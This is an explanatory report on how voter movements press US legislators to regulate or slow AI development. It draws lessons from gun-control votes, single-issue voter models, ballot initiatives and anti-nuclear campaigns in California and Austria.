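# Voter movements to regulate or slow AI development: how they work and what earlier campaigns show

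## How voters can push legislators to restrict a technology

Voter movements to regulate or slow AI organize to make elected officials' seats depend on whether they restrict the technology. Precedents include campaigns over guns, nuclear power, nuclear weapons, genetically modified food, online privacy and the climate. In the United States, the AI movements became a visible part of electoral politics in 2025 and 2026. Much of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

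In early 2026, 65% of adult US citizens said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). In a Gallup poll, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed.

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described the states as legislating in the absence of one. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), found no consensus on what a final bill would contain. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that House Republicans still hoped to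 pass their own bill before the new Congress met on January 3, 2027. That bill would also have to pass the Senate to become law.

General gridlock does not explain the gap, because Congress has passed a bill that speeds approvals for projects on federal land. Those projects include data centers, the buildings full of computers that train or run AI models and other software. The House approved the bill 249 to 176 on December 1, after the Senate had passed it, and President Trump had signaled that he would sign it, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026).

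### From opinion to law

Several things must happen before public opinion, as measured in a poll, leads to a lasting law. People must hold an opinion and care about it enough for it to affect how they vote. Some of them must then vote differently, and a legislator must believe that they will. Someone must write a bill, Congress or a state legislature must pass it, and the law must remain in force. A movement can achieve most of these steps without securing a lasting restriction.

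Public support is the easiest part of a campaign to obtain and also the easiest to misread, because poll answers depend on the alternative offered. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that commissions polls, reported asking 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 about banning a local data center. 57% chose the ban over a data center with no AI-specific rules, and 38% chose it over one with mandatory safeguards. A company could therefore reduce support for a ban by offering safeguards, without changing anyone's view of AI. People also hold conflicting opinions. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI, but most also thought the country had to develop it faster than China, so a legislator can quote whichever answer supports their position.

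Salience is how much an issue weighs in a voter's choice. A voter may favor strict rules on AI but choose a candidate based on food prices. In *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (March 2026), Sanders and Schneier judged that arguments about dignity and authenticity had little political salience, while fights over data centers were already mobilizing both progressives and Trump supporters. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) expected AI to be "background music" to worries about the economy. In one exit poll that November, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This is some evidence that AI mattered more than the analyst expected, though voters can call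 an issue a major factor and still choose the same candidate as before.

Single-issue voters, who will switch candidates over one policy, have leverage only when the candidates differ on it. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Many voters are therefore open to persuasion but have no obvious party to reward. When a candidate does stand out on the issue, a small number of switchers can decide a close race. A legislator who won by 4,000 votes would lose if 2,001 supporters moved to the opponent, because each switch narrows the margin by two votes.

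Legislators can see how many votes they won, but they have to guess why people voted as they did. Organizers try to influence that guess with polls, letters and crowded public meetings, though a colleague's defeat helps them most. Their opponents try to influence it with money, often through super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. The super PAC Leading the Future had raised $125 million by early 2026 to work against candidates who favor regulation, according to GZERO Media. Such a fund probably has some of its effect in races it never enters, because legislators drop bills to avoid its advertising.

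Even a legislator who feels the pressure needs a bill that colleagues will support. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Neither party had settled on a plan. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium (a legal halt, usually for a fixed period, to building or permitting something), saying the country would lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He said this seven weeks before an election, which suggests that he did not expect voters to punish him for it. Legislators can also respond to pressure with a weaker measure than voters wanted. The only measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to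 News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

Passing a law is difficult, unusually so in Washington, and a law that passes can still fail. Courts may strike it down, agencies may not enforce it, or a legislature may rewrite it once the public is paying less attention. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it, the governor signed a replacement based on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many of the safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

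### The channels of electoral pressure

General elections reach the most voters, but their results don't show clearly what voters think of any one policy, because every candidate stands for dozens. Some candidates narrow the choice by focusing on a few issues. According to Crowell & Moring, William Lawrence won a Michigan seat in the House in November 2026 after he centered his campaign on opposing local data centers and called for a pause in AI development. (A pause is a temporary halt to developing AI above a stated capability or computing threshold.) His win is better evidence of voters' views on AI than his party's national victory, though he too was running in a very good year for Democrats.

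A primary is the election in which a US party chooses its candidate. Fewer people vote in it than in a general election, and the candidates agree on most things, so voters may choose between them on an issue that would never decide a general election. In a district that one party always wins, the primary may be the only election the incumbent has reason to fear losing. Opponents of regulation can use primaries too. *Why I'm Nervous as Hell*, an opinion piece in The New Republic, argued that a Republican senator who cast the deciding vote for a Democratic priority would be sure to face a well-financed primary challenge.

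Ballot measures let voters decide a policy question directly. A measure that citizens put on the ballot by petition is called an initiative, and one that a public body puts there is often called a referendum. In November 2026 voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centers, by Crowell & Moring's count. The United States holds no national ballot measures, and only about half of the states allow initiatives, so ballot measures cannot by themselves produce a federal law. An initiative can still lead to bargaining within a state. In California, for instance, legislators normally cannot amend an initiative that has passed without voters' approval, so they may prefer to pass a milder law of their own while the sponsors can still withdraw the initiative.

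Forming a new party is a more drastic step, and its value depends on the electoral system. Under proportional representation, where parties win seats in proportion to their share of the vote, a party with a tenth of the vote can enter parliament and bargain for a place in government. In most American elections, the candidate with the most votes takes the seat, so a party with a tenth of the vote usually wins nothing. It can take enough votes from a major-party candidate to make them lose, but that candidate is likely to be the one who agreed with it more.

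Pledges and scorecards work by informing voters. A pledge is a written promise that a candidate makes before the election, and a scorecard grades incumbents on their votes. Few people follow committee amendments, so voters can use the grades to decide whom to reward or punish. However, candidates can sign a vague pledge without committing to much, and a scorecard needs recorded votes, which party leaders can prevent by keeping bills off the floor.

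A credible threat of a primary challenge or ballot initiative can influence a legislator and costs much less than carrying it out. The threat stays credible only while the movement's record supports it. A group that announces challenges and loses them badly shows legislators that they can ignore it.

### Four demands that campaigns run together

Candidates of both parties campaigned in 2026 on job losses, utility bills and children's time with chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). None of these issues is a demand to slow frontier AI. "Regulating AI" covers at least four policies, which apply to different people and would affect the speed of AI development very differently.

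A town can refuse a permit for a data center, a county can declare a moratorium, and a state can withdraw tax breaks or raise what operators pay for power. According to GZERO Media, Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia in 2025 partly by arguing that data centers should pay their fair share for electricity. Residents feel the effects of these limits directly, which helps with organizing. The effect on frontier AI is less certain, since a company blocked in one county may build in the next.

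Rules on AI products govern what companies sell and how people use it. They cover issues such as children's online safety, fraud, and deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people). Keith reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants states to keep authority over these issues and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A company could obey all the product rules and still train more powerful models.

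Safety duties for frontier developers typically require the few companies that train the largest models to publish a safety plan, report incidents and admit outside auditors. The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill in late 2026, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These duties add costs and perhaps delays, but they allow development to continue.

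A pause or a ban would stop AI development, at least above some threshold. Proposed bans usually concern superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most or all domains, though bills define the term differently. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria in one Senate bill include the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

Besides imposing safety duties, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 80% of adults support federal authority to block a risky system. A general ban is much less popular. The AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, although they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The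 question about standards described them as preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, which probably increased support for them. Even so, not everyone who dislikes unregulated AI supports a pause, and a vote against a data center is even weaker evidence of support for one.

### The American hurdles

In the US Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill that the majority supports, a practice known as the filibuster. Democrats gained nine seats in November 2026 but remain four votes short of 60, as Mesa explained in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (2026). Bills on spending and taxes can pass with 51 votes through budget reconciliation, but strict rules limit what those bills can contain, and a requirement to test AI models would be hard to include. A simple majority could also change the 60-vote rule,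 but Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, has not committed to doing so.

A bill that passes both houses then needs the president's signature. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at no fewer than 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Roll Call reported that Trump has called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and opposes new restrictions on American AI companies. Schumer conceded after the election that the president would not sign everything Democrats passed, according to Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era* (2026). Abolishing the filibuster might therefore change little before 2029, as Independent Voter News's *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) pointed out about Democratic plans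 in general. Legislators can sometimes get around both the filibuster and the veto by attaching a provision to a bill that the other side needs. In November 2026, members of both parties were trying to add limits on AI chip exports to the annual defense bill, according to Lau and colleagues.

State legislatures can pass AI laws without waiting for Congress. They enacted 131 AI bills in 2025, according to a technology trade group cited by Broadband Breakfast. But a federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but the order is not a statute and cannot override them by itself.

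Congress can preempt state laws with a ceiling, which forbids states to go further than the national rule, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. A ceiling could undo years of state victories in one vote. But companies want a single national rule and may accept federal requirements to get it, which gives a movement something to bargain with.

### Questions for comparing campaigns

Five questions make it possible to compare AI campaigns with earlier ones: who mobilized, what channel they used, what opposition they faced, what legislators conceded, and whether the concessions lasted. A campaign may count any concession as a victory, whether it is a hearing, a nonbinding resolution or a statute that stops construction. Judging whether a concession lasted requires looking at later years, when the organizers have stopped campaigning but the industry is still active. Each case also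 has a rival explanation, because legislators may have acted in response to an accident, a change in costs or their own convictions, in which case they would have done the same without pressure from voters.

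## Gun votes in the US Senate: why a committed minority can beat a large majority

On December 14, 2012, a gunman killed twenty children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Gun-control advocates asked Congress to ban assault weapons and high-capacity magazines and to expand background checks for gun buyers. They soon saw that the Senate would not pass either ban, so they concentrated on background checks. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed an amendment that would have required checks for private sales at gun shows and online. In polls from early 2013, 86% to 92% of Americans supported such checks, according to VoxEU (2013). The amendment failed on April 17, 2013.

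Most senators voted for it, but it fell short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) argues that the more than 40 senators who voted against such a popular measure were responding to the small number of voters who would choose a candidate based on guns alone. Most of those voters opposed new gun laws.

Political economists call gun control a secondary issue, meaning that only a minority of voters care about it intensely. In Gallup surveys from 2017, fewer than 2% of respondents named gun control as the country's most important problem. A senator who votes against the majority on such an issue will lose few of their votes, because most of them choose candidates for other reasons.

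### How the model works

The politician in the model wants to stay in office and to vote according to personal conviction or the party line. The politician votes on the secondary issue once in each half of the term, and the election comes at the end. Most voters base their vote on a main issue, such as public spending, and on how much they like the incumbent. Bouton and colleagues left the main issue out of their published equations but reported that including it gives similar results.

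Two minorities, one on each side, base their votes on the secondary issue. The strength of each depends on its size multiplied by how much its members care. Voters also remember a senator's recent votes better than older ones, so a vote in the second half of the term has more effect on the election.

Take a legislator who believes in a gun rule and is deciding whether to vote against it. Four quantities matter:

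- D is the number of people who will vote on the issue and oppose the rule, minus the number who will vote on it and support the rule.
- k is the share of these single-issue voters who know how the legislator voted.
- g is the increase in the chance of reelection from each vote gained.
- c is the chance of reelection that the legislator would give up in order to vote by conviction.

Opposing the rule instead of backing it raises the legislator's chance of reelection by g × k × D. The legislator abandons the rule if this gain is larger than c, that is, if D is larger than c / (g × k). Supporters of the rule who will not change their vote over it have no effect on D, however many there are.

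Because k is larger late in the term, a smaller D is enough to change the legislator's vote at that point. If D is below the late threshold, the legislator backs the rule both times. If D is above the early threshold, the legislator opposes it both times. Between the two thresholds, the legislator backs the rule early in the term and opposes it as the election approaches. (This assumes that each vote against conviction costs the legislator the same amount.)

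This is why Bouton and colleagues expected senators to change position only where the minority is of intermediate size. A minority above the upper threshold has more power, since it gets its way for the whole term, but its influence is harder to detect because the senator's votes never change.

### An example with 100,000 voters

Suppose a district has 100,000 voters. Of these, 70,000 favor a rule, and 1% of them, or 700 people, will choose a candidate based on it. The other 30,000 oppose the rule, and 10% of them, or 3,000 people, will do the same. D, the opponents' lead among people who vote on the issue, is therefore 2,300, even though supporters outnumber opponents in the district by more than two to one.

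The remaining 96,300 voters choose for other reasons. The table shows the result for different leads among these voters, assuming all the single-issue voters know the legislator's position.

| Legislator's lead among the other 96,300 voters | Result after backing the rule | Result after opposing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 behind | Loses by 7,300 | Loses by 2,700 |
| 1,000 ahead | Loses by 1,300 | Wins by 3,300 |
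| 10,000 ahead | Wins by 7,700 | Wins by 12,300 |

The rule decides the election only if the candidates are within 2,300 votes (about 2.4 percentage points) of each other among all other voters. In a less competitive district, the same 3,000 voters can't change the outcome.

Legislators do not know the margin in advance, so they have to weigh probabilities. Suppose the lead among the other voters is equally likely to be anything from 10,000 behind to 10,000 ahead. Each vote gained then raises the chance of winning by 0.01 percentage points. If 30% of single-issue voters know about an early vote and 90% know about a late one, opposing the rule raises that chance by 6.9 points early in the term and 20.7 points late. A legislator who would give up as much as 10 points to vote by conviction backs the rule early and opposes it later. With these numbers, such a legislator changes position if D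 is between about 1,100 and 3,300. A legislator who is certain to be at least 20,000 votes ahead gains nothing by changing.

The rule's supporters can either persuade opponents or get more people who already agree with them to decide their vote on the issue. If support rose to 90,000 and the percentages stayed the same, 900 single-issue supporters would still face 1,000 single-issue opponents. Without persuading anyone, supporters could draw level if 4.3% of the original 70,000, about 3,000 people, decided their vote on the rule instead of 1%. Persuading 20,000 opponents would therefore achieve slightly less than getting another 2,300 existing supporters to care enough to vote on the issue.

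### What senators did as elections approached

Senators serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats come up for election every two years, so on any given vote some senators are closer to reelection than others. Bouton and colleagues compared senators in the last two years of their terms with the rest, and also compared the same senator at different points in a term. The second comparison deals with the possibility that party leaders schedule gun votes when particular senators are up for reelection.

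The study's lists of votes came from three advocacy groups: Gun Owners of America, the League of Conservation Voters and the National Right to Life Committee. The study used party as a stand-in for senators' convictions, assuming that Democrats favor gun control and environmental rules and that Republicans oppose both.

| Issue | Votes studied | Who shifted in the last two years of a term | Difference between senators | Change within the same senator |
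|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 15 votes, 1994–2012 | Democrats, toward gun rights | 7.0 to 8.5 points | About 10 points |
| Environment | 397 votes, 1971–2012 | Republicans, toward environmental rules | 1.7 to 2.2 points | 1.3 to 1.4 points |
| Reproductive rights | 51 votes, 1997–2012 | Neither party | No significant difference | No significant change |

Tom Harkin, a Democrat from Iowa, cast 11 of the gun votes. He voted for the gun-rights side once, in 2008, and that was the only one of the 11 votes in the last two years of a term.

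On reproductive rights, senators of both parties voted with their party throughout their terms. This helps to rule out a simpler explanation of the gun votes, that senators drift toward the center before every election. Abortion has similar numbers of committed voters on both sides, so D is close to zero and a senator has nothing to gain by changing position.

Democrats seeking reelection became 8 to 12 points more likely to vote with the gun-rights minority as their terms ended. Retiring senators showed no such shift, and neither did senators who had won their last election by more than about 42 points. This is what one would expect if fear of losing caused the change. But only 14 of the 83 senators in this part of the data were retiring and only 14 held safe seats, so Bouton and colleagues could have missed a moderate shift in either group.

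They also tested the claim about intermediate size, measuring the gun-rights minority in each state by subscriptions to *American Rifleman* and *American Hunter*, two magazines of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun-rights organization. Democrats shifted before elections in states with an intermediate number of subscribers, but did not shift significantly in states with the fewest or the most. Republicans showed a similar pattern on the environment, except that the effect faded only in states with the largest membership in environmental groups.

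These effects change few Senate votes. If a party has 50 senators and 17 of them will face voters within two years, a shift of 8 points changes one or two votes. A shift of 2 points, as on the environment, changes a third of a vote on average. The environmental result, though smaller, is the closer parallel for a movement that wants to restrict an industry. But these figures include only changes during a term. They leave out senators who side with a committed minority for all six years, so they probably understate its total influence.

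The gun estimate also deserves some caution because it rests on 15 votes, all chosen by a gun-rights group. In an early version of the research, which the same economists summarized on VoxEU, the effect on Democrats was between 15.3% and 18.9%, roughly twice the final estimate. They also wrote there that their model would have correctly predicted 93 of 99 senators' votes on the 2013 background-check amendment, leaving out the majority leader, Harry Reid, who voted no for procedural reasons. That is only slightly better than guessing by party alone, which would have got 91 right, because four Republicans voted for the amendment and four Democrats other than Reid voted against it.

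Those four Democrats fit the theory fairly well. Mark Pryor of Arkansas, Mark Begich of Alaska and Max Baucus of Montana represented states with many gun owners and held seats that were up for election in 2014. Heidi Heitkamp of North Dakota had just won her seat, so an approaching election cannot explain her vote, though a large minority of gun voters could. Pryor and Begich lost in 2014 even though they had opposed the amendment, and Mary Landrieu of Louisiana and Kay Hagan of North Carolina, who had voted for it, also lost. It was a bad year for Democrats in conservative states, and a few thousand gun voters could not have saved any candidate who was far behind.

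### Governors who cannot run again

Term limits offer another test of the same idea. A governor who cannot run again has no reason to please single-issue voters, so their policies should change in the final term. List and Sturm (2006), in *How Elections Matter*, looked for this change in environmental spending in 48 states from 1970 to 2000. They counted spending on fish and game, forests and parks, and other natural resources, which together made up about 1.8% of state general spending.

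In their model, voters are unsure of a governor's views on the environment. A governor who privately opposes environmental spending may approve it in the first term to build a reputation with voters who care about it, then cut it once reelection is impossible. Where the committed voters dislike environmental policy, a governor who privately favors it should do the opposite.

List and Sturm classified the eight states with the highest membership in environmental organizations as green. In those states, governors in their last permitted term spent less on the environment than governors who could run again, by about 6.3% of the average across all states. In the other states, they spent about 4% more. Where elections were close, the differences grew to about 20% less in green states and about 9.2% more elsewhere. The differences disappeared for governors who had won around 65% to 70% of the vote.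 This matches the example above, in which single-issue voters have no leverage over a legislator with a large lead.

Membership in the three largest environmental organizations in these states ranged from 0.25% of the population in Mississippi to just over 2% in Vermont. Even allowing for voters who cared about the environment but never joined a group, a few percent of the electorate seems to have been enough to change a state budget.

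The result for green states, however, depends on which states are counted as green. When List and Sturm put ten states in the green group instead of eight, the difference between green states and the others was no longer statistically significant. Bouton and colleagues also noted that governors who win a second term may differ from those who lose in ways that affect policy. They avoid this problem by comparing the same senator over time.

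A governor's incentives may also affect companies. *Electoral Incentives and Firm Behavior* (2016) found that US power plants spent less on reducing water pollution, and polluted more, when a Democratic governor could not run again. The plants appeared to be responding to weaker enforcement. A concession that depends on the next election can therefore end even if the law stays in place.

### Why a ballot measure changes the result

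Gun-control supporters lose in the model because each voter has only one vote to cover many issues. A person who favors background checks but cares more about taxes will vote for the candidate whose tax policy they prefer. Besley and Coate argued in *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (2008) that this bundling can lead elected officials to adopt policies on a particular issue that are far from what the majority wants. An initiative puts the issue to a separate vote, so people can support background checks without giving up their preferred tax policy.

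*Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* models an election in which each party chooses a candidate with a position on public spending and a position on a regulation. Most voters want the regulation, but each party would lose some of its own supporters if it nominated a candidate who supported it. Under certain conditions, both parties nominate opponents of the regulation. The paper proves that the majority then has no chance of getting the regulation by electing candidates, but has some chance if citizens can propose an initiative. An interest group can reduce that chance by spending against the initiative, but it can no longer rely on the two parties to keep the question away from voters.

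In November 2014, Washington State voters approved background checks for private gun sales by about 59% to 41%, a year and a half after the US Senate had rejected a similar policy. This result fits the theory well, though 59% is far below the 90% support found in polls. In 2016, a background-check measure passed in Nevada with just over 50% of the vote, and another failed in Maine with about 48%.

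These results suggest that some of the 90% support in 2013 was soft. People who agree with a general question in a poll may vote against a specific law after reading its details or seeing advertisements against it. According to Bouton and colleagues, a majority in the polls can also shrink or lose at the ballot box because committed voters are more willing to turn out and to pay for the signature gathering that puts a measure on the ballot. An initiative reduces a committed minority's advantage but does not remove it.

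Winning the vote was also not enough in Nevada. The measure required the FBI to run the background checks, but the FBI declined, and the state did not enforce the law. The legislature had to pass a new version in 2019.

### Money, identity and party

Gun groups' political spending, the most common rival explanation for the 2013 vote, does not appear to explain it fully. Senators who received more money from these groups were more likely to vote for gun rights, as the economists acknowledged on VoxEU. But Democrats still shifted as elections approached, even after the economists accounted for each senator's contributions. Lobbying expenditure on gun regulation was also small, at about 2% of what the finance and insurance industry spent.

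The environmental evidence supports the same conclusion. In the 1998 governors' races in the eight green states, environmental groups gave $26,856 in total, while electric utilities gave $837,122 and oil and gas companies gave $1,097,620. List and Sturm concluded that environmental groups could hardly have influenced policy through donations alone.

Neither comparison settles how much money matters in general. Figures for campaign contributions exclude independent advertising, on which the NRA has often spent more than on contributions to candidates. In all of these studies, the committed minority also faced either little opposing money or money that was spread over many other issues. The studies are therefore weak evidence about a contest in which one side has a large super PAC devoted to a single issue, as opponents of AI regulation do.

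A second explanation is organization. The NRA had about 4 million members at the time of the 2013 vote. It grades politicians, sends its members magazines and runs shooting courses and competitions that bring gun owners together. The political scientist Matthew Lacombe argued in *Firepower* (2021) that the NRA spent decades teaching its members to see gun ownership as part of who they are, and to treat gun laws as an attack on people like them. This helps explain why gun owners care so much more than their opponents do, which Bouton and colleagues take as given.

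Organization and single-issue voting are therefore hard to separate. A group that tells members how their senator voted raises k, and one that makes members care more raises D. Either group also has to convince the senator that its members will act. The political scientist Kristin Goss, whom VoxEU quoted, described gun owners as a "highly motivated, intense minority" facing a "relatively apathetic majority." A movement without clubs, magazines or a shared identity would need another way to keep people committed between elections, and people who know an issue mainly from the news have fewer reasons to meet.

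Party is the most serious rival explanation for how senators vote on guns. Republicans in the Senate data were about 42 percentage points more likely than Democrats to vote for gun rights, while an approaching election made Democrats 7 to 10 points more likely to do so. The gap between the parties has also grown. In 1994 the House passed a ban on many assault weapons by 216 to 214, with 38 Republicans in favor and 77 Democrats against. When the House voted on a similar ban in 2022, two Republicans supported it and five Democrats opposed it.

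This sorting weakens the mechanism in the model, which needs voters who might support either party. If nearly all committed gun owners already vote Republican, a Democratic senator can't win them over by opposing a gun law. They then have influence mainly in Republican primaries, where they can punish a Republican who compromises. Bouton and colleagues' data end in 2012, when several Democratic senators still represented rural states with many gun owners. Republicans have since won most of those seats, so the measured shift is probably smaller today.

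The Anti-Saloon League shows how much a single-issue movement can achieve when its voters will cross party lines. The League began in Ohio in 1893 and organized through Protestant churches to ban the sale of alcohol. The older Prohibition Party ran its own candidates and won few offices. The League instead asked its supporters to vote for whichever major-party candidate would vote "dry," even one who drank. In 1905 it campaigned against Myron Herrick, the Republican governor of Ohio, after he weakened a bill that would have let neighborhoods ban saloons. Herrick lost while other Republicans on the statewide ticket won, which was unusually clear evidence that voters had switched over one issue. Congress approved a constitutional amendment on prohibition in 1917, and the states ratified it by January 1919. The League had help from the federal income tax, which had made the government less dependent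 on liquor taxes, and from the First World War, which had turned many Americans against German-American brewers. The League had won over enough legislators to change the Constitution, but it could not keep public support for prohibition once people had lived under it. Another amendment repealed prohibition in 1933, less than 14 years after it took effect.

### Building single-issue voters for gun control

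After Sandy Hook, gun-control supporters tried to build the bloc of committed voters they had lacked. The day after the shooting, Shannon Watts, a mother of five in Indiana, started a Facebook group that became Moms Demand Action. It joined with a mayors' group funded by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, to form Everytown for Gun Safety in 2014. Much like the NRA, Everytown recruits local volunteers, sends candidates questionnaires and endorses those who support its policies.

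Gun-control groups did best in states that were already moving toward the Democrats. Everytown spent heavily in Virginia's 2019 elections, Democrats won control of the legislature, and in 2020 the state required background checks on all gun sales. But Virginia had been moving toward the Democrats for years, so the new majority might have passed the law without Everytown's help.

Congress passed a gun law in June 2022, after gunmen killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The Senate vote was 65 to 33, with 15 Republicans in favor despite the NRA's opposition. The law added checks on buyers under 21 and gave states money for programs such as removing guns from people a court considers dangerous. It did not include the general checks on private sales that had failed in 2013.

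The timing of those Republican votes fits the model well. Four of the 15 senators were retiring that year, and only two, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Todd Young of Indiana, were running for reelection in 2022. Eight of the other nine would not face voters for four years, and the ninth would not for two. A movement that needs votes from the other party may find them most easily among legislators whom voters cannot soon punish, although the movement's own voters cannot soon reward those legislators either.

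Even if gun-control groups recruit as many single-issue voters as the NRA, they may not get the laws they want. With equal numbers on each side, D falls to zero and legislators vote with their party, as they did on abortion. This would help gun-control supporters, since Democrats would no longer have a reason to defect. But supporters would still need enough Democratic seats, or enough Republican votes, to overcome a filibuster.

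## Nuclear power: referendums, Green parties and reactor moratoriums

Opponents of nuclear power tried to stop a technology that governments, utilities and most trade unions wanted, so their campaigns are the closest precedent for halting frontier AI. They had more success than most movements. Austria never switched on the reactor it had built, Italy and Germany closed all of theirs, and more than a dozen American states restricted new ones. Voters influenced these decisions through initiatives, referendums and the new Green parties. But nuclear power was also becoming more expensive, and accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011) frightened people far from the sites.

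### California's Proposition 15

In 1976 California had three nuclear plants in operation, four under construction and 24 planned, according to *Special Report*, an election guide from that year. On June 8, Californians voted on Proposition 15, an initiative that would have allowed nuclear power only on two conditions. The $560 million federal cap on compensation for a nuclear accident would have to be lifted, and two-thirds of the state legislature would have to find that reactor safety systems worked and that radioactive waste could be stored safely.

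If the cap stayed in place for a year, existing plants would have to cut their output to 60% of the licensed level, with further cuts of 10% a year after five years. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) calculated that the initiative, if fully implemented, would have prevented new construction after June 1979 and ended nuclear power in the state by June 1987. Opponents said the initiative was a disguised shutdown rather than the safety rule its supporters described. Utilities and reactor manufacturers had $7 million to spend against it, compared with the supporters' $1 million.

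On June 2, six days before the vote, the legislature passed three bills. Two barred new plants until the federal government had approved a way to reprocess used fuel and a way to dispose of highly radioactive waste. The third ordered a study of building reactors underground. The restrictions did not apply to plants already running or largely built. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the legislature passed these laws as an alternative to Proposition 15, and they would not have taken effect if voters had approved it.

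Voters rejected the initiative by 67.49% to 32.51%, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)*. The Environmental Law Reporter suggested that the three bills might have convinced undecided voters that anything harsher was premature. *California's Proposition 15*, an analysis by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), attributed the defeat more to the opposition's warnings about higher costs and lost jobs, and to poor management of the campaign for the initiative. PG&E had an interest in that explanation, but it also concluded that voters had found the initiative too drastic.

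The milder laws proved strict because there was, and still is, no approved method of waste disposal. In 1978 the state rejected the Sundesert plant, planned for the desert near Blythe, after its backers had spent $100 million on it. Utilities finished the four plants under construction but built none of the 24 they had planned. The movement lost the vote two to one but still got most of what it wanted on new plants, probably because legislators acted while they thought the initiative might pass.

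Two utilities sued, arguing that federal law preempted California's waste-disposal rule. Congress had reserved reactor safety for the federal government, so a state could not legally impose a moratorium based on safety fears like the movement's. California said its concern was economic, because without a disposal method a reactor might run out of storage space and have to close. The Supreme Court accepted this explanation and upheld the rule in 1983, declining to investigate the legislators' real motives. Proposition 15, which referred openly to harm from radiation, would probably have failed the same test.

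Opponents put similar initiatives on the ballot in six other western and midwestern states in November 1976 and lost all of them. Voters approved restrictions on new plants in Montana in 1978 and in Oregon in 1980, but Maine voters refused three times in the 1980s to close the state's only reactor. People seem to have been more willing to block new plants than to give up one that was already supplying their electricity.

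### Austria's vote on a finished reactor

Austria was an exception, although its reactor had not yet supplied any electricity. After parliament unanimously approved a nuclear plant, construction began in 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube northwest of Vienna. In 1976 the government started a campaign to educate the public about the benefits of nuclear power, but the campaign set off a public argument, and large demonstrations followed in 1977. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, decided to settle the matter with a referendum, which he expected to win.

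On November 5, 1978, Austrians voted on a law to permit the peaceful use of nuclear power, including the start-up of the Zwentendorf plant. They rejected it by 1,606,777 votes (50.47%) to 1,576,709 (49.53%), on a turnout of 64%. If 15,035 of the no voters had voted yes, the plant would have opened. It had cost about 5.2 billion schillings, or roughly 1.4 billion euros in today's money, and it never produced any power.

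Pelinka (1983), in *The nuclear power referendum in Austria*, described the campaign as indirectly a contest between the government and the opposition, with the trade unions and employers' associations both siding with the government. The conservative People's Party had supported nuclear power but opposed opening this plant. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave some of the party's voters a reason to vote no that was unrelated to nuclear power. In Vorarlberg, a conservative state in the far west with a strong local campaign, about 85% voted no. The margin was so small that either Kreisky's hint or the Vorarlberg campaign could have changed the result.

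Kreisky stayed in office, and in May 1979 his party won the largest share of the vote in its history. Evidently many people who had rejected his reactor still wanted him as chancellor, which fits Besley and Coate's argument about unbundling. The two results also show that a movement can win a referendum without enough single-issue voters to threaten a party at the next election.

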